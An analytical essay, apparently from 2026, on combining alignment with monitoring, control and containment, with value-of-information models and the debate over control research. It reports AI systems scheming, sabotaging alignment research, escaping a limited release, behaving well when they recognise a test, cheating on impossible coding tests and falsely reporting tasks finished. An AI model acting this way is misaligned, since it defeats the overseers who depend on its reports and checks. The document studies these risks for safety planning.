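Under the veto, a run needs every reviewer's approval, so a single reviewer can stop an unsafe one. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time, while a majority would notice it only 50% of the time. However, a veto also stops more sound runs. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of sound runs, a single veto would stop 27% of them and a majority vote about 3%.

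Three reviewers who read the same document could easily overlook the same flaw. The dissenting report may reduce this risk if its writer looks for evidence that the training team left out.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's layers of protection as backups, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. OpenAI depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains broader access. It requires a safety review before each new stage of development or access.

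In the combined plan, the risk is the probability that alignment fails times the share of failures that the safeguards miss. Suppose a developer wants to keep the risk at 1%. If alignment holds with probability 0.3 during training, the safeguards together can miss no more than 1.4% of failures. If broader access later raises their joint miss rate to 10%, alignment has to hold with probability at least 0.9. A developer who can't show that alignment has improved by then should either keep access narrow or accept more risk.

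In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes a news report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its authority. This suggests that OpenAI treats adequate alignment as a condition of release, even with other layers of protection in place. The case is ambiguous, though, because OpenAI's chief executive called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

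### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence at Google DeepMind, one at the model level and one at the system level. Of the three companies' accounts, theirs is closest to the diagram of the combined plan, because the system-level defences are specifically for cases in which the model is misaligned.

Even so, whoever runs the model doesn't choose the defences alone. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's internal governance bodies review and approve the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). These bodies could reasonably require both lines of defence, even though either might be enough in a particular case.

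| Developer | How the parts prevent harm | What the developer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | safeguards can catch what alignment misses | enough evidence of both kinds to support a risk rating |
| OpenAI | each layer can limit the failure of another | documentation of every layer before training continues |
| Google DeepMind | system-level defences work if the model is misaligned | approval of a response plan after an alert |

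### Requiring every safeguard

Developers have good reason to require every safeguard, because they can't know in advance which one will work. If teams could skip a safeguard whenever another seemed sufficient, each team might skip a different one, or they might all rely on the same one, which could have an undiscovered flaw.

Requiring every part of a safety plan to be ready also causes delays. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter security standards came at great cost and delayed its research. If alignment evidence, monitoring and containment each had an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, there would be only a 51% chance that all three were. The part furthest behind determines when the whole plan is ready, so a developer may put most of its effort there even if work on another part would reduce the risk more.

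A rule that sets a minimum standard for each safeguard can also favour the riskier of two plans. Suppose the rule forbids any safeguard that misses more than 50% of failures, and alignment fails with probability 0.664 as before.

| Miss rates of the three safeguards | Meets the rule? | Risk if independent | Risk if the best safeguard turns out to be useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | yes | 8.3% | 16.6% |
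| 5%, 60%, 60% | no | 1.2% | 23.9% |

The second plan fails the rule, even though it carries about a seventh of the first plan's risk if the estimates are right. The first plan is safer only if the developer has badly misjudged the best safeguard. A minimum standard for each part is therefore most useful when developers have little evidence about how well their safeguards work. As that evidence improves, a limit on total risk becomes more attractive.

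## When is it worth finding out whether one alignment component holds?

Finding out whether an alignment component holds is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the developer does. In the running example, a system without safeguards would be too dangerous to deploy even if persistence held, and a system with very strong safeguards would be safe enough to deploy even if persistence failed. Learning whether persistence holds is therefore useful only when the safeguards are somewhere in between.

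### Learning a fact and changing it

The value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before making a decision. When attitudes to risk don't matter, analysts usually measure it as an expected amount of money, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. A test showing that persistence has failed doesn't make the system any less misaligned, so it helps only if the developer does something different as a result.

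Ronald Howard illustrated this in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96.

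The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company can do more with it. A company that knows the rival bid can win the contract whenever it wants by bidding slightly less. If it knows only its own cost, it can adjust its bid to 1 plus half the cost, but it still doesn't know whether that bid will win.

Howard also used the clairvoyant to set a limit on spending. No real study can be worth more than perfect information, so the company shouldn't pay accountants more than 1/96 to estimate its cost.

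### The decision to deploy

Suppose a developer can hold back a system, for a payoff of 0, or deploy it, for a payoff of 1 if it is safe and −10 if it causes a catastrophe. (These payoffs are illustrative, like the other figures in the example.) If the risk of catastrophe is r, the expected payoff from deployment is

(1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r

Deployment is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. The combined plan's risk is 9.3%, just above this threshold, so the developer should not deploy.

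Now suppose the developer can first learn whether persistence holds. If it does, alignment depends only on specification and training, which hold together with probability 0.56. The risk falls to 0.44 × 0.14, or 6.2%, and deployment has an expected payoff of 0.32. If persistence fails, alignment fails too, so the risk is 14% and the developer holds back, as before. Persistence holds with probability 0.6, so the information is worth 0.6 × 0.32, or 0.19.

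| Joint miss rate of the safeguards | Risk if persistence holds | Risk if persistence has failed | Value of learning whether it holds | Value of making it hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguards) | 44% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 6.2% | 14% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 5% | 0 | 0.12 |

In the bottom row, the developer deploys regardless of the test result. Making persistence hold is still worth 0.12, because it lowers the risk of that deployment. In the top row, even making persistence hold is worth nothing to this decision, because the risk would still be 44%, which is far too high. Making it hold could still be worth a great deal as one step in a longer research programme.

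### The useful range of safeguard strength

The information has value only if good and bad news lead to different decisions. The developer must hold back after bad news, which means that M, the joint miss rate, is above 1/11. The developer must also deploy after good news, which means that 0.44 · M is below 1/11. Together these conditions give

0.091 < M < 0.207

Within this range, the value of the information rises from 0.04 at a joint miss rate of 0.10 to a maximum of 0.20 at 0.137, then falls to 0.02 at 0.20. It is highest where the developer, without the information, would be indifferent between deploying and holding back. The running example is close to that point, so few sets of safeguards would make the information more valuable.

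Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, derive the same kind of threshold for engineers who must either accept a structure or replace it. They assume that a replacement would almost never fail, so replacing is worthwhile when the probability of failure exceeds the cost of replacement divided by the cost of failure. In one example, replacement costs 1 million, failure costs 100 million, and the structure has a 0.74% probability of failure. The threshold is 1%, so the engineers keep the structure. Learning the true value of an uncertain input helps them only if it raises the calculated probability of failure above 1%.

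The useful range depends heavily on the size of the loss. A loss of 10 is much too small for a catastrophe that damages humanity. With a loss of 1,000, the developer should deploy only if the risk is below about 0.1%, and the useful range covers joint miss rates from 0.10% to 0.23%. The safeguards in the running example miss 14%, which is far above that range, so learning about persistence would be worth nothing.

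The upper end of the range is about 2.3 times the lower end, whatever the loss, because the risk is that many times as high if persistence fails as if it holds. Progress on the other two components, specification and training, widens the range. If each held with probability 0.9, learning that persistence holds would leave only a 19% chance of misalignment, and with the original payoffs the range would extend up to a joint miss rate of 0.48.

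A test is worth less to a developer who is already fairly sure whether persistence will hold. Without a test, a developer who thinks it has a 90% chance of holding would deploy, so the information is worth only 0.05 to them. One who gives it a 20% chance would not deploy, and the information is worth 0.06.

### Why high Birnbaum importance is not enough

Birnbaum importance measures how much a plan's reliability changes per unit change in the reliability of one part. It doesn't account for whether learning about that part would change a decision. Persistence has a Birnbaum importance of 0.56 without safeguards, seven times as high as in the combined plan. Yet learning whether persistence holds has no value without safeguards and a value of 0.19 with them.

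The two measures rank the parts of the running example in the same order. For a safeguard, we want to learn whether it would prevent the harm if alignment failed.

| Part | Birnbaum importance | Value of learning whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.232 | 0.60 |
| Control procedures | 0.186 | 0.50 |
| Containment | 0.133 | 0.30 |
| Persistence in new situations | 0.078 | 0.19 |
| Training that instils it | 0.067 | 0.14 |
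| Correct specification | 0.059 | 0.09 |

The figures for safeguards are upper limits, because a developer who tests monitoring usually gets a better estimate of its miss rate, not certainty about whether it will work when it is needed.

*Optimal Inspection of Network Systems via Value of Information Analysis* (Lin, Song and Pozzi, 2021) explains when such a ranking can be trusted. For each part, it compares the system's risk after a good inspection result with the risk after a bad one. If the range between these two risks for one part contains the range for another, the part with the wider range is at least as valuable to inspect, whatever the costs of failure and repair. That part also has at least as high a Birnbaum importance, but a higher importance doesn't guarantee that one range contains the other.

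Finding out whether persistence holds changes the risk to 6.2% if it does and 14% if it doesn't. The figures are 7.3% and 14% for training, and 8.1% and 14% for specification, so persistence is the best component to learn about at any threshold. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, when inspections are equally accurate, the most valuable part to inspect is the least reliable one in a series system and the most reliable one in a parallel system, even if the parts depend on one another.

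The risk ranges for containment and persistence overlap, but neither lies entirely within the other. News about containment moves the risk to 0 or 13.3%. If the developer's threshold were 13.5% instead of 9.1%, the developer would deploy by default. Bad news about persistence would change that decision, but even the worst news about containment would not. Learning about containment would therefore be worth nothing, despite its higher Birnbaum importance.

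Lin and colleagues give an example with a larger reversal. Two parts play identical roles in a network, but part 1 fails with probability 1% and part 2 with probability 20%.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the part works | 0.90% | 0.52% |
| Risk if the part has failed | 20.0% | 3.38% |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.191 | 0.029 |
| Share of the value of perfect information, for a manager who is otherwise indifferent | 17% | 42% |

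Part 1 has almost seven times the Birnbaum importance, but inspecting it is worth less than half as much. A failure there would be alarming, but the manager already expects the part to be working. Birnbaum importance measures how far apart the two possible results are, not how likely each one is.

The same thing happens in the combined plan when the components hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Specification and persistence then have almost equal importance, at 0.133 and 0.136, but learning whether persistence holds is worth three times as much as learning whether specification does, because persistence is three times as likely to have failed.

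### Learning about several components

In the bidding example, knowing both the cost and the lowest rival bid is worth 29/96, more than the sum of their separate values, 28/96. Once the company knows the rival bid, learning its own cost is worth 2/96 instead of 1/96, because it can then win the contract exactly when the price would cover the cost.

Without safeguards, this effect is much stronger for alignment. Learning about any one or two of the components is worth nothing. Even if persistence and training both hold, doubts about the specification leave a risk of 20%. But a developer who learns about all three will find, with probability 0.336, that the system is fully aligned and can be deployed for a payoff of 1, so learning about all three is worth 0.34.

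With the running example's safeguards, learning one fact reduces the value of learning the other. Learning about persistence and training together is worth 0.29, less than the 0.33 total of their separate values. Safeguards therefore let a developer act on partial knowledge of alignment. If a research programme can test only one component in the next few years, its results will be more useful if decent safeguards exist by then.

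### Good news about persistence as evidence about the safeguards

In the two-world example, persistence never holds in the hard world, so a developer who learns that it holds also learns that the world is easy and the safeguards are strong. The joint miss rate in the easy world is 3.7%, so the risk falls from 16.3% to 0.44 × 0.037, or 1.6%, and deployment has an expected payoff of 0.82. The probability of finding that persistence holds is still 0.6, so the information is worth 0.49, compared with 0.19 when the parts were independent.

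All of this value comes from what the developer learns about the safeguards from persistence. Averaged over both worlds, the safeguards miss about 25% of alignment failures. If that figure stayed the same after good news about persistence, the risk would still be 10.8% and the developer would still hold back.

| What the developer learns | Value if the parts are independent | Value in the two-world example |
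|---|---|---|
| Whether the specification is correct | 0.09 | 0 |
| Whether training instils it | 0.14 | 0 |
| Whether persistence holds | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Which world it is | – | 0.61 |

Specification and training are each as likely to hold in one world as in the other, so finding out whether they hold doesn't help us tell which world we are in. Even if we learn that one of them holds, the risk stays near 16% because we could still be in the hard world.

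Learning whether the world is easy or hard is more useful than learning whether persistence holds, because persistence can fail in either world. If it has failed, the two worlds are equally likely, and in the easy one the safeguards would still keep the risk to 3.7%. A developer who knows only that persistence has failed faces an average risk of 38% and doesn't deploy, even if the world is easy. If the developer knows that the world is easy, they deploy whether or not persistence holds, so also learning about persistence wouldn't change their decision.

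Testing a safeguard can also provide evidence about which world we are in. Monitoring catches about 82% of failures in the easy world and 10% in the hard one. Suppose testers stage one failure that is as hard to catch as a real one would be in the same world. If monitoring catches it, the probability of the easy world rises from 80% to 97%, and the probability that persistence holds rises from 60% to 73%. This single test is worth 0.36, and ten such tests would be worth about 0.61, almost exactly as much as learning directly which world we are in.

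Reaching the deployment decision through such a test may therefore take fewer resources than studying persistence directly. The test works only if the staged failures become harder to catch in the hard world, as real ones do. If testers use a weak model to imitate a strong one, monitoring will perform well in both worlds and they will learn little.

### Imperfect tests

A real test may fail a system in which persistence holds or pass one in which it doesn't. In the original example with independent parts, a test that makes each error 10% of the time is worth 0.15, compared with 0.19 for a perfect test. A test that passes 90% of systems in which persistence holds, but also half of those in which it doesn't, is worth 0.07.

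Even such a poor test has some value here because the prior risk of 9.3% needs to fall only slightly before deployment is worthwhile, and if a flawed system passes the test, the safeguards still stop 86% of failures.

Test errors matter much more in the two-world example. Suppose a test passes every system in which persistence holds and, in the easy world, fails every system in which it doesn't. In the hard world, a capable system may recognise the test and behave well, a problem that METR raised about Anthropic's assessments. Deployment in the hard world has an expected payoff of −7.0, so even a few wrong passes there greatly reduce the test's value. That value falls from 0.49 to 0.35 if the test passes 10% of flawed systems in the hard world, and to zero if it passes 35%.

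A test that passes 35% of flawed systems in the hard world and none in the easy one passes only 17.5% of flawed systems overall. If the parts of the plan failed independently, a test with that error rate would still be worth 0.16. But the common cause concentrates the errors in the hard world, where the safeguards are also weak, so the overall error rate is a poor measure of whether a test is good enough to support deployment.

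### When the developer's model is wrong

Straub and colleagues show that the value of information can't be negative for someone who updates correctly and then makes the best choice. This holds only if the developer's probabilities are right, and information can be harmful if they are not.

Suppose the two-world example describes reality, but the developer multiplies the average figures as if the parts were independent, calculates a risk of 9.3%, and does not deploy. If a perfectly accurate test then shows that the specification is correct, the calculated risk falls to 8.1% and the developer deploys, but the true risk is 16.0% and the expected payoff is −0.76. The chance of this result is 80%, so offering the test lowers the developer's expected payoff by 0.61.

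The harm comes from a mistaken belief about how the safeguards fail, so a more accurate test of the specification would not prevent it. A developer this close to the threshold should check the joint miss rate before acting on evidence that one component holds.

A mistaken prior about persistence itself does less damage if the test is perfect. Once the developer knows that persistence holds, the earlier estimate of 0.6 no longer affects the calculated risk. The mistake only changes how valuable the developer expects the test to be.

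Some people may reasonably refuse to put a precise probability on the hard world. The standard guarantee that information is harmless then no longer holds. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that when probabilities are ambiguous, the value of information may be negative, depending on a person's attitude to ambiguity. This weakens the common argument that a developer should always accept free information, but it doesn't imply that the information in this example would be harmful.

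### The cost of waiting

The calculations so far leave out the time it takes to get the answer. A serious study of persistence could take months, and the benefit of deployment might shrink in the meantime, for example because a competitor releases a similar system.

If waiting reduces the benefit of a safe deployment from 1 to 0.8, learning about persistence in the original example is worth 0.08 instead of 0.19. It is worth nothing if waiting removes more than about 34% of the benefit. In the two-world example, the study is worthwhile until the loss reaches 83%, because a good result there makes deployment much safer.

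A developer who would otherwise deploy at once loses more by waiting. With a joint miss rate of 0.12, the risk is 8.0% and immediate deployment has an expected payoff of 0.12. An instant answer about persistence would raise that payoff by 0.13, but an answer that took long enough to reduce the benefit of deployment to 0.8 would raise it by only 0.01.

A limited release can sometimes provide the information without a long wait. Suppose a small release has a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the expected harm of a full one. In the original example, it lowers the developer's expected value by about 0.002. If it reveals whether persistence holds, that knowledge raises the expected value of the remaining nine tenths of the deployment by 0.17. But a system might behave well until it has broad access, in which case a small release would reveal nothing. A small release may also carry much more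 than a tenth of the expected harm, since a system that escapes from it could do as much harm as one in full use.

### Information that redirects research

Information about a component can be valuable even if it never directly affects deployment, because it can help researchers decide where to work. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish "global" decisions about a whole system from "local" decisions about which parts to repair, and treat them as separate problems.

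Suppose the developer can fund one project before deciding whether to deploy, and the project will ensure that one alignment component of the developer's choice holds. Without further information, the best choice is persistence, because it is the component most likely to have failed. But if the developer learns that persistence already holds, it can use the project to secure the training component instead, and then only the specification remains in doubt.

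| Joint miss rate | Value for deployment alone | Value for choosing the project and then deciding on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 (no safeguards) | 0 | 0 |

For this decision, finding out is useful over a much wider range of joint miss rates. With strong safeguards, the developer will deploy in any case, but can still avoid wasting the project on a component that already holds. With weaker safeguards, if the developer learns that persistence holds and then succeeds in a project on training, an unacceptable system can become acceptable, provided the joint miss rate is no higher than 0.45.

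Without safeguards, a single project is not enough. Even if persistence turned out to hold and the project repaired training, the specification would still leave a 20% risk. Suppose the developer could fund two projects. With no information, the best two would be persistence and training, which would leave the same 20% risk, and the developer would not deploy. If the developer first learned that persistence held, they could fund specification and training instead, and the system would be fully aligned. Learning about persistence would then be worth 0.6, although it is worth nothing to someone who can only choose between deploying today's system and holding it back.

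These figures assume that every project succeeds, but real research projects sometimes fail. If the projects succeeded less often, a correct choice between them would be worth less. The answer must also arrive before the developer has committed the money and researchers, or it won't help in choosing projects.

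## Should the next researcher work on alignment or on safeguards?

If alignment and safeguards are equally hard to improve, the next researcher should work on aligning the superintelligent systems that may come later rather than on safeguards for the first dangerous systems. Safeguards are the better choice if they are much easier to improve, or if they help people get trustworthy research out of early AI systems. Researchers disagree about whether either condition holds, and much of the debate has taken place on the forum LessWrong.

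### The case for moving to safeguards

Mark Xu works on alignment, but in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* he urges his colleagues to consider changing fields. AI control is research on how to stay safe from an AI system and still get useful work from it, even if it is misaligned. It covers all three safeguards in the running example, not only the control procedures.

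Xu starts from the premise that people should move between the fields until one more person would reduce the risk by the same amount in either. He guesses that his readers would reach this balance at about an even split, and that an alignment researcher therefore has roughly a 45% chance of doing more good in control. That figure makes sense if few readers worked on control at the time. For example, if nine in ten worked on alignment, four of those nine (44%) would have to move to reach an even split.

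One of Xu's premises is that alignment comes in degrees. Safeguards lower the degree of alignment a system needs before people can use it for valuable work, such as research on alignment itself. He compares a developer without safeguards to a hedge fund that protects its trading strategies only by hiring loyal people and keeping them happy. A sensible fund would also make the strategies hard to steal.

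Xu also thinks the same effort makes more progress on safeguards than on alignment. Security specialists already know a lot about protecting secrets from insiders, and researchers can test safeguards in realistic scenarios without first settling what deception is or how likely it is. Xu expects this to make the work easier to automate and to do in a hurry. He adds that security professionals could judge an argument for a safeguard, while no such profession exists for alignment proposals. Such arguments matter only if developers make them, and one of the researchers behind the work on control came to doubt that they would. That researcher therefore regretted having concentrated on safeguards that don't involve looking inside a model, which he had favoured because it is easier to make a clear and cautious safety argument for them. OpenAI later demanded safety documentation before training could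 continue, which suggests that he may have been too pessimistic.

Xu traces the neglect of control to the idea of a "pivotal act", a single action that ends the danger from AI. People who expect one will care mostly about a system powerful and trustworthy enough to carry it out. Xu thinks many smaller steps could have the same effect, and that early AI systems will help with them because they may greatly speed up AI research before they can do everything a person can. Safeguards would keep those systems from escaping or doing other harm while people use them to work on alignment.

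Some research could help both fields. One commenter points out that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could support alignment or monitoring, as could tests for dangerous capabilities. A researcher may therefore contribute to both without changing jobs. Xu wants more people to ask how their work would help if it failed to produce an aligned system.

### The case against

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth objects that control addresses a small part of the danger. He distinguishes early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people, from superintelligence. Control research mostly aims to stop early systems from scheming, which means covertly working against their developers. Wentworth considers estimates of 2% to 20% sensible for the chance that such scheming succeeds, but he thinks superintelligence is far more dangerous unless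 someone solves hard technical problems first.

In the scenario he considers typical, a developer asks an early system how to align a superintelligence. The system produces "slop", work that looks fine but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer without building the superintelligence, and the alignment team has experience only with weaker systems. The team accepts the answer, the developer goes ahead, and people discover the mistake too late or never. The early system never tried to do harm, so a safeguard against deliberate harm would not have caught the mistake.

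Asking the system to check its own work may not help. Wentworth expects it would be easier for the system to find arguments that persuade these particular researchers than to solve the problem. The system may also favour ideas the team already likes, because training rewarded it for agreeing with people.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limitations, but he found it very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thinks it is clearly valuable to stop scheming systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He also counts getting useful research from a scheming system as part of control, although the field had mostly studied how to prevent catastrophes.

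About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither had argued against the other's central claim. He expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### A model with two stages

We can add Wentworth's second stage to the running example. The first stage is the combined plan as before, which avoids catastrophe with probability 0.907. The second is superintelligence, which we assume goes well with probability 0.3 and depends on alignment alone. Both stages have to go well, so

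probability of overall success = 0.907 × 0.3 ≈ 0.272

The figure of 0.3 is illustrative. It could also represent a longer series of handovers, since Wentworth expects several generations of AI that each have to solve alignment for the next. If three handovers each succeed with probability 0.67, the chance that all three succeed is about 0.3.

| One-point improvement | Gain in overall success |
|---|---|
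| Second-stage success | 0.907 points |
| Monitoring in the first stage | 0.070 points |
| Persistence in the first stage | 0.024 points |

A one-point gain in second-stage success is worth 13 times as much as a one-point gain in monitoring. If both gains take the same resources, the monitoring gain is as valuable only if it also raises second-stage success by about 0.92 points ((0.907 − 0.070) / 0.907).

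The last row shows that the stage matters more than the choice between alignment and safeguards. A researcher who improves the alignment of early systems but not later ones does even less good per point than one who improves monitoring. Wentworth acknowledges that part of his criticism of control also applies to much practical alignment research.

### Do safeguards help in the second stage?

The choice between alignment and safeguards depends heavily on the assumption that safeguards do nothing in the second stage, which is a claim about structure. One supporter of control expects control to break down around when systems become slightly smarter than any person, unless it turns out to be easy or developers do it very well. Shlegeris thinks control would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems.

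If safeguards still stopped one in five second-stage failures, second-stage success would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. Raising second-stage alignment by one percentage point would then add 0.73 points to overall success, and cutting the safeguards' joint miss rate in that stage by one point would add 0.63. Even safeguards this weak would make the two kinds of work almost equally valuable, if a one-point improvement in either took the same effort.

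Some critics argue that safeguards are useful only for a short period, from when a system could take over without them until a system can defeat them. They expect alignment methods to keep working for longer, because training shapes the system's goals, whereas a safeguard has to withstand a capable opponent. Some of them would put about eight people on alignment for each one on safeguards. Supporters answer that safeguards are useful before this period too, since a system too weak to take over could still sabotage the research meant to align its successors.

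First-stage safeguards can therefore affect the second stage by protecting research. The size of that effect depends on why second-stage alignment would fail. In the next table, the chance of second-stage success is the chance that no undetected sabotage occurs times the chance that the research is good enough if none occurs. We assume that the chance of undetected sabotage is proportional to monitoring's miss rate.

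| | Errors are the main problem | Sabotage is a major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of undetected sabotage | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that research without sabotage is good enough | 33% | 50% |
| Second-stage success | 30% | 30% |
| Second-stage success if monitoring caught all sabotage | 33% | 50% |
| Rise in second-stage success per point on monitoring | 0.08 points | 0.50 points |
| Total gain in overall success per point on monitoring | 0.15 points | 0.52 points |

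The left column is close to Wentworth's view and the right column to Shlegeris's, though neither of them gave these figures. They could agree that the second stage has a 30% chance of going well and still value monitoring very differently. In both columns, a one-point improvement in monitoring falls short of the 0.92-point rise needed to break even at equal cost, but in the right column it produces more than half that rise.

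### How likely is the second stage to go well?

The more pessimistic people are about superintelligence, the less they should value safeguards that help only in the first stage, because surviving that stage is worth little if the second will almost certainly fail.

One commenter tried to refute Wentworth with a numerical version of his own model, with a 10% risk in the first stage and a 99% risk in the second. A billion dollars spent on control would halve the first risk, and a billion spent on alignment would lower the second to 98%. The overall chance of success would rise from 0.90% to 0.95% with control and to 1.8% with alignment. The commenter concluded that both were worth a billion dollars. That may be right for a funder who can afford both, but for someone who has to choose, alignment would, by these figures, add 18 times as much to the chance of success.

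The more optimistic someone is about the second stage, the more reason they have to care about the first. The next table shows this for three levels of second-stage success. As in the one-stage comparison, it matters whether we measure improvement in points or in halvings.

| Second-stage success | Gain from one point on monitoring | Gain from halving monitoring's miss rate | Gain from halving the chance of second-stage failure |
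|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 points | 0.05 points | 44.9 points |
| 0.30 | 0.070 points | 1.4 points | 31.7 points |
| 0.93 | 0.216 points | 4.3 points | 3.2 points |

In every row, each added point of second-stage success raises overall success by 0.907 points, so if a point takes equal effort either way, improving the second stage always beats improving monitoring. If halving the chance of failure takes equal effort at either stage, monitoring becomes the better choice once second-stage success exceeds 0.907, because the first stage is then more likely to fail. The top right figure is hardly realistic, since halving a 99% chance of failure would mean solving half of a problem that looks almost hopeless.

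Some people have moved towards the bottom row. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Transformer maintains that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

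Xu and Wentworth disagreed about how much anyone can know in advance about where the bottlenecks are. Wentworth called work that doesn't address a bottleneck "approximately useless", and noted that Xu had described control as tractable and neglected but had not called it important. Xu answered that people should work where effort reduces the risk fastest, which may not be where the risk is largest. He was also very unsure where the bottlenecks were, and thought that trying out a neglected field such as control would help find them. Wentworth agreed that this can be a good reason to work in a neglected field, but thought that people already knew enough in this case.

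The two-stage model supports part of each position. About 87% of its failures happen in the second stage, but that alone isn't enough to decide where the next researcher should work. A first-stage improvement is nearly useless only in the top row.

### What would an improvement cost?

Xu argues that safeguards are tractable, which is a claim about how much effort progress takes. If monitoring affects only the first stage, it is the better choice when raising second-stage success by a point takes more than 13 times as much effort as raising first-stage success by a point. The threshold falls to about 6 times if monitoring also prevents a little sabotage of research, and to 1.7 times if sabotage is a major problem, as in the right column of the earlier table.

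No one has measured how much work it takes to raise each stage's chance of success by a percentage point. Wentworth believes that humanity has no idea how to align a superintelligence, which suggests that a point at the second stage takes a great deal of work. This weakens his case, because easier progress on safeguards might then do more good. He answers that a thousand people working on a major bottleneck, each with a low chance of success, usually do more good than a thousand making steady progress elsewhere.

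The model partly supports his view. Suppose a thousand researchers were certain to halve monitoring's miss rate, and this helped only in the first stage. Their work would add 1.4 percentage points to the overall chance of success. Another thousand researchers trying to solve second-stage alignment completely would add as much, on average, if they had a 2.2% chance of succeeding. But they would add nothing if they had no chance, and it is hard to tell a 2% chance from none when nobody knows how to approach the problem.

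Progress also takes less work in a neglected field, because the first people to join can take the easiest projects. Suppose every doubling of either field's workforce adds the same number of points, to monitoring in one field and to second-stage success in the other. One more person then adds half as many points in a field twice as large, so the best division of researchers is in proportion to the value of a point in each field.

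| What monitoring does | Best share of researchers on safeguards |
|---|---|
| Helps only in the first stage | 7% |
| Also prevents sabotage, but errors are the main problem | 14% |
| Also prevents sabotage, which is a major problem | 37% |

Shlegeris's figure of 20% lies between the last two rows. Xu's even split also depends on tractability. In the last row, it would require that doubling the safeguards workforce add 1.7 times as many points as doubling the alignment workforce. These shares are based on treating monitoring as typical of all safeguards, and returns in a real field may fall faster or more slowly than assumed here.

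When one area is neglected, people who disagree about the ideal split can also agree on where the next researcher should work. If only 5% of researchers worked on safeguards, the next one should join them according to all three rows, but if 25% did, this would be true only for the last row.

### Can early AI systems do trustworthy alignment research?

The strongest case for safeguards is that they might make it safe to use early AI systems for alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith calls the goal an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would meet this description. Carlsmith expects an MVP to be much easier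 to build, and once built, it would speed up the rest of the work.

Like Wentworth, Carlsmith worries about systems that fail without scheming. A system may tell researchers what they want to hear or cheat on their tests, and researchers may be unable to tell whether its work is good. He considers these problems manageable in empirical alignment research, which people can check with experiments, as in physics or biology. He is less confident about conceptual research, such as overall strategies and theories that nobody can test yet, which people check mainly by thinking and arguing about it. His plan is to automate empirical research first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research.

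If the early systems might be scheming, Carlsmith would first look for a different plan. As a fallback, such systems could be used behind safeguards for research that people can check thoroughly. He thinks this should be temporary, with the aim of producing enough research to rule out scheming in later systems.

A supporter of control thinks that huge amounts of AI labour on empirical methods might cut the risk of failure by three quarters, where success means producing AI systems trustworthy and capable enough to take over decisions about further AI development. If the risk of second-stage failure fell by the same factor, from 70% to 17.5%, the overall chance of success would rise from 27% to 75%. This gain could be attributed to safeguards only to the extent that the labour would have been unsafe or unreliable without them.

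Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute raise a worry close to Wentworth's in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that even if research systems are not scheming, they could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of whether the next model is safe. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, or rely on arguments that no person can follow. Physicists can correct such errors by repeated testing, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

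Current models show signs of the problem, particularly on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tests that were impossible to pass, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors easily because it is clear what a correct answer would look like.

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies may share an assumption. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten tests would clear a scheming model half the time. If the tests are independent and all ten clear the model, the probability that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a false assumption that would make all ten clear any model, the probability falls only to 9.2%. Ten copies of one AI system are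 more likely to share such an assumption than ten people from different backgrounds.

### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

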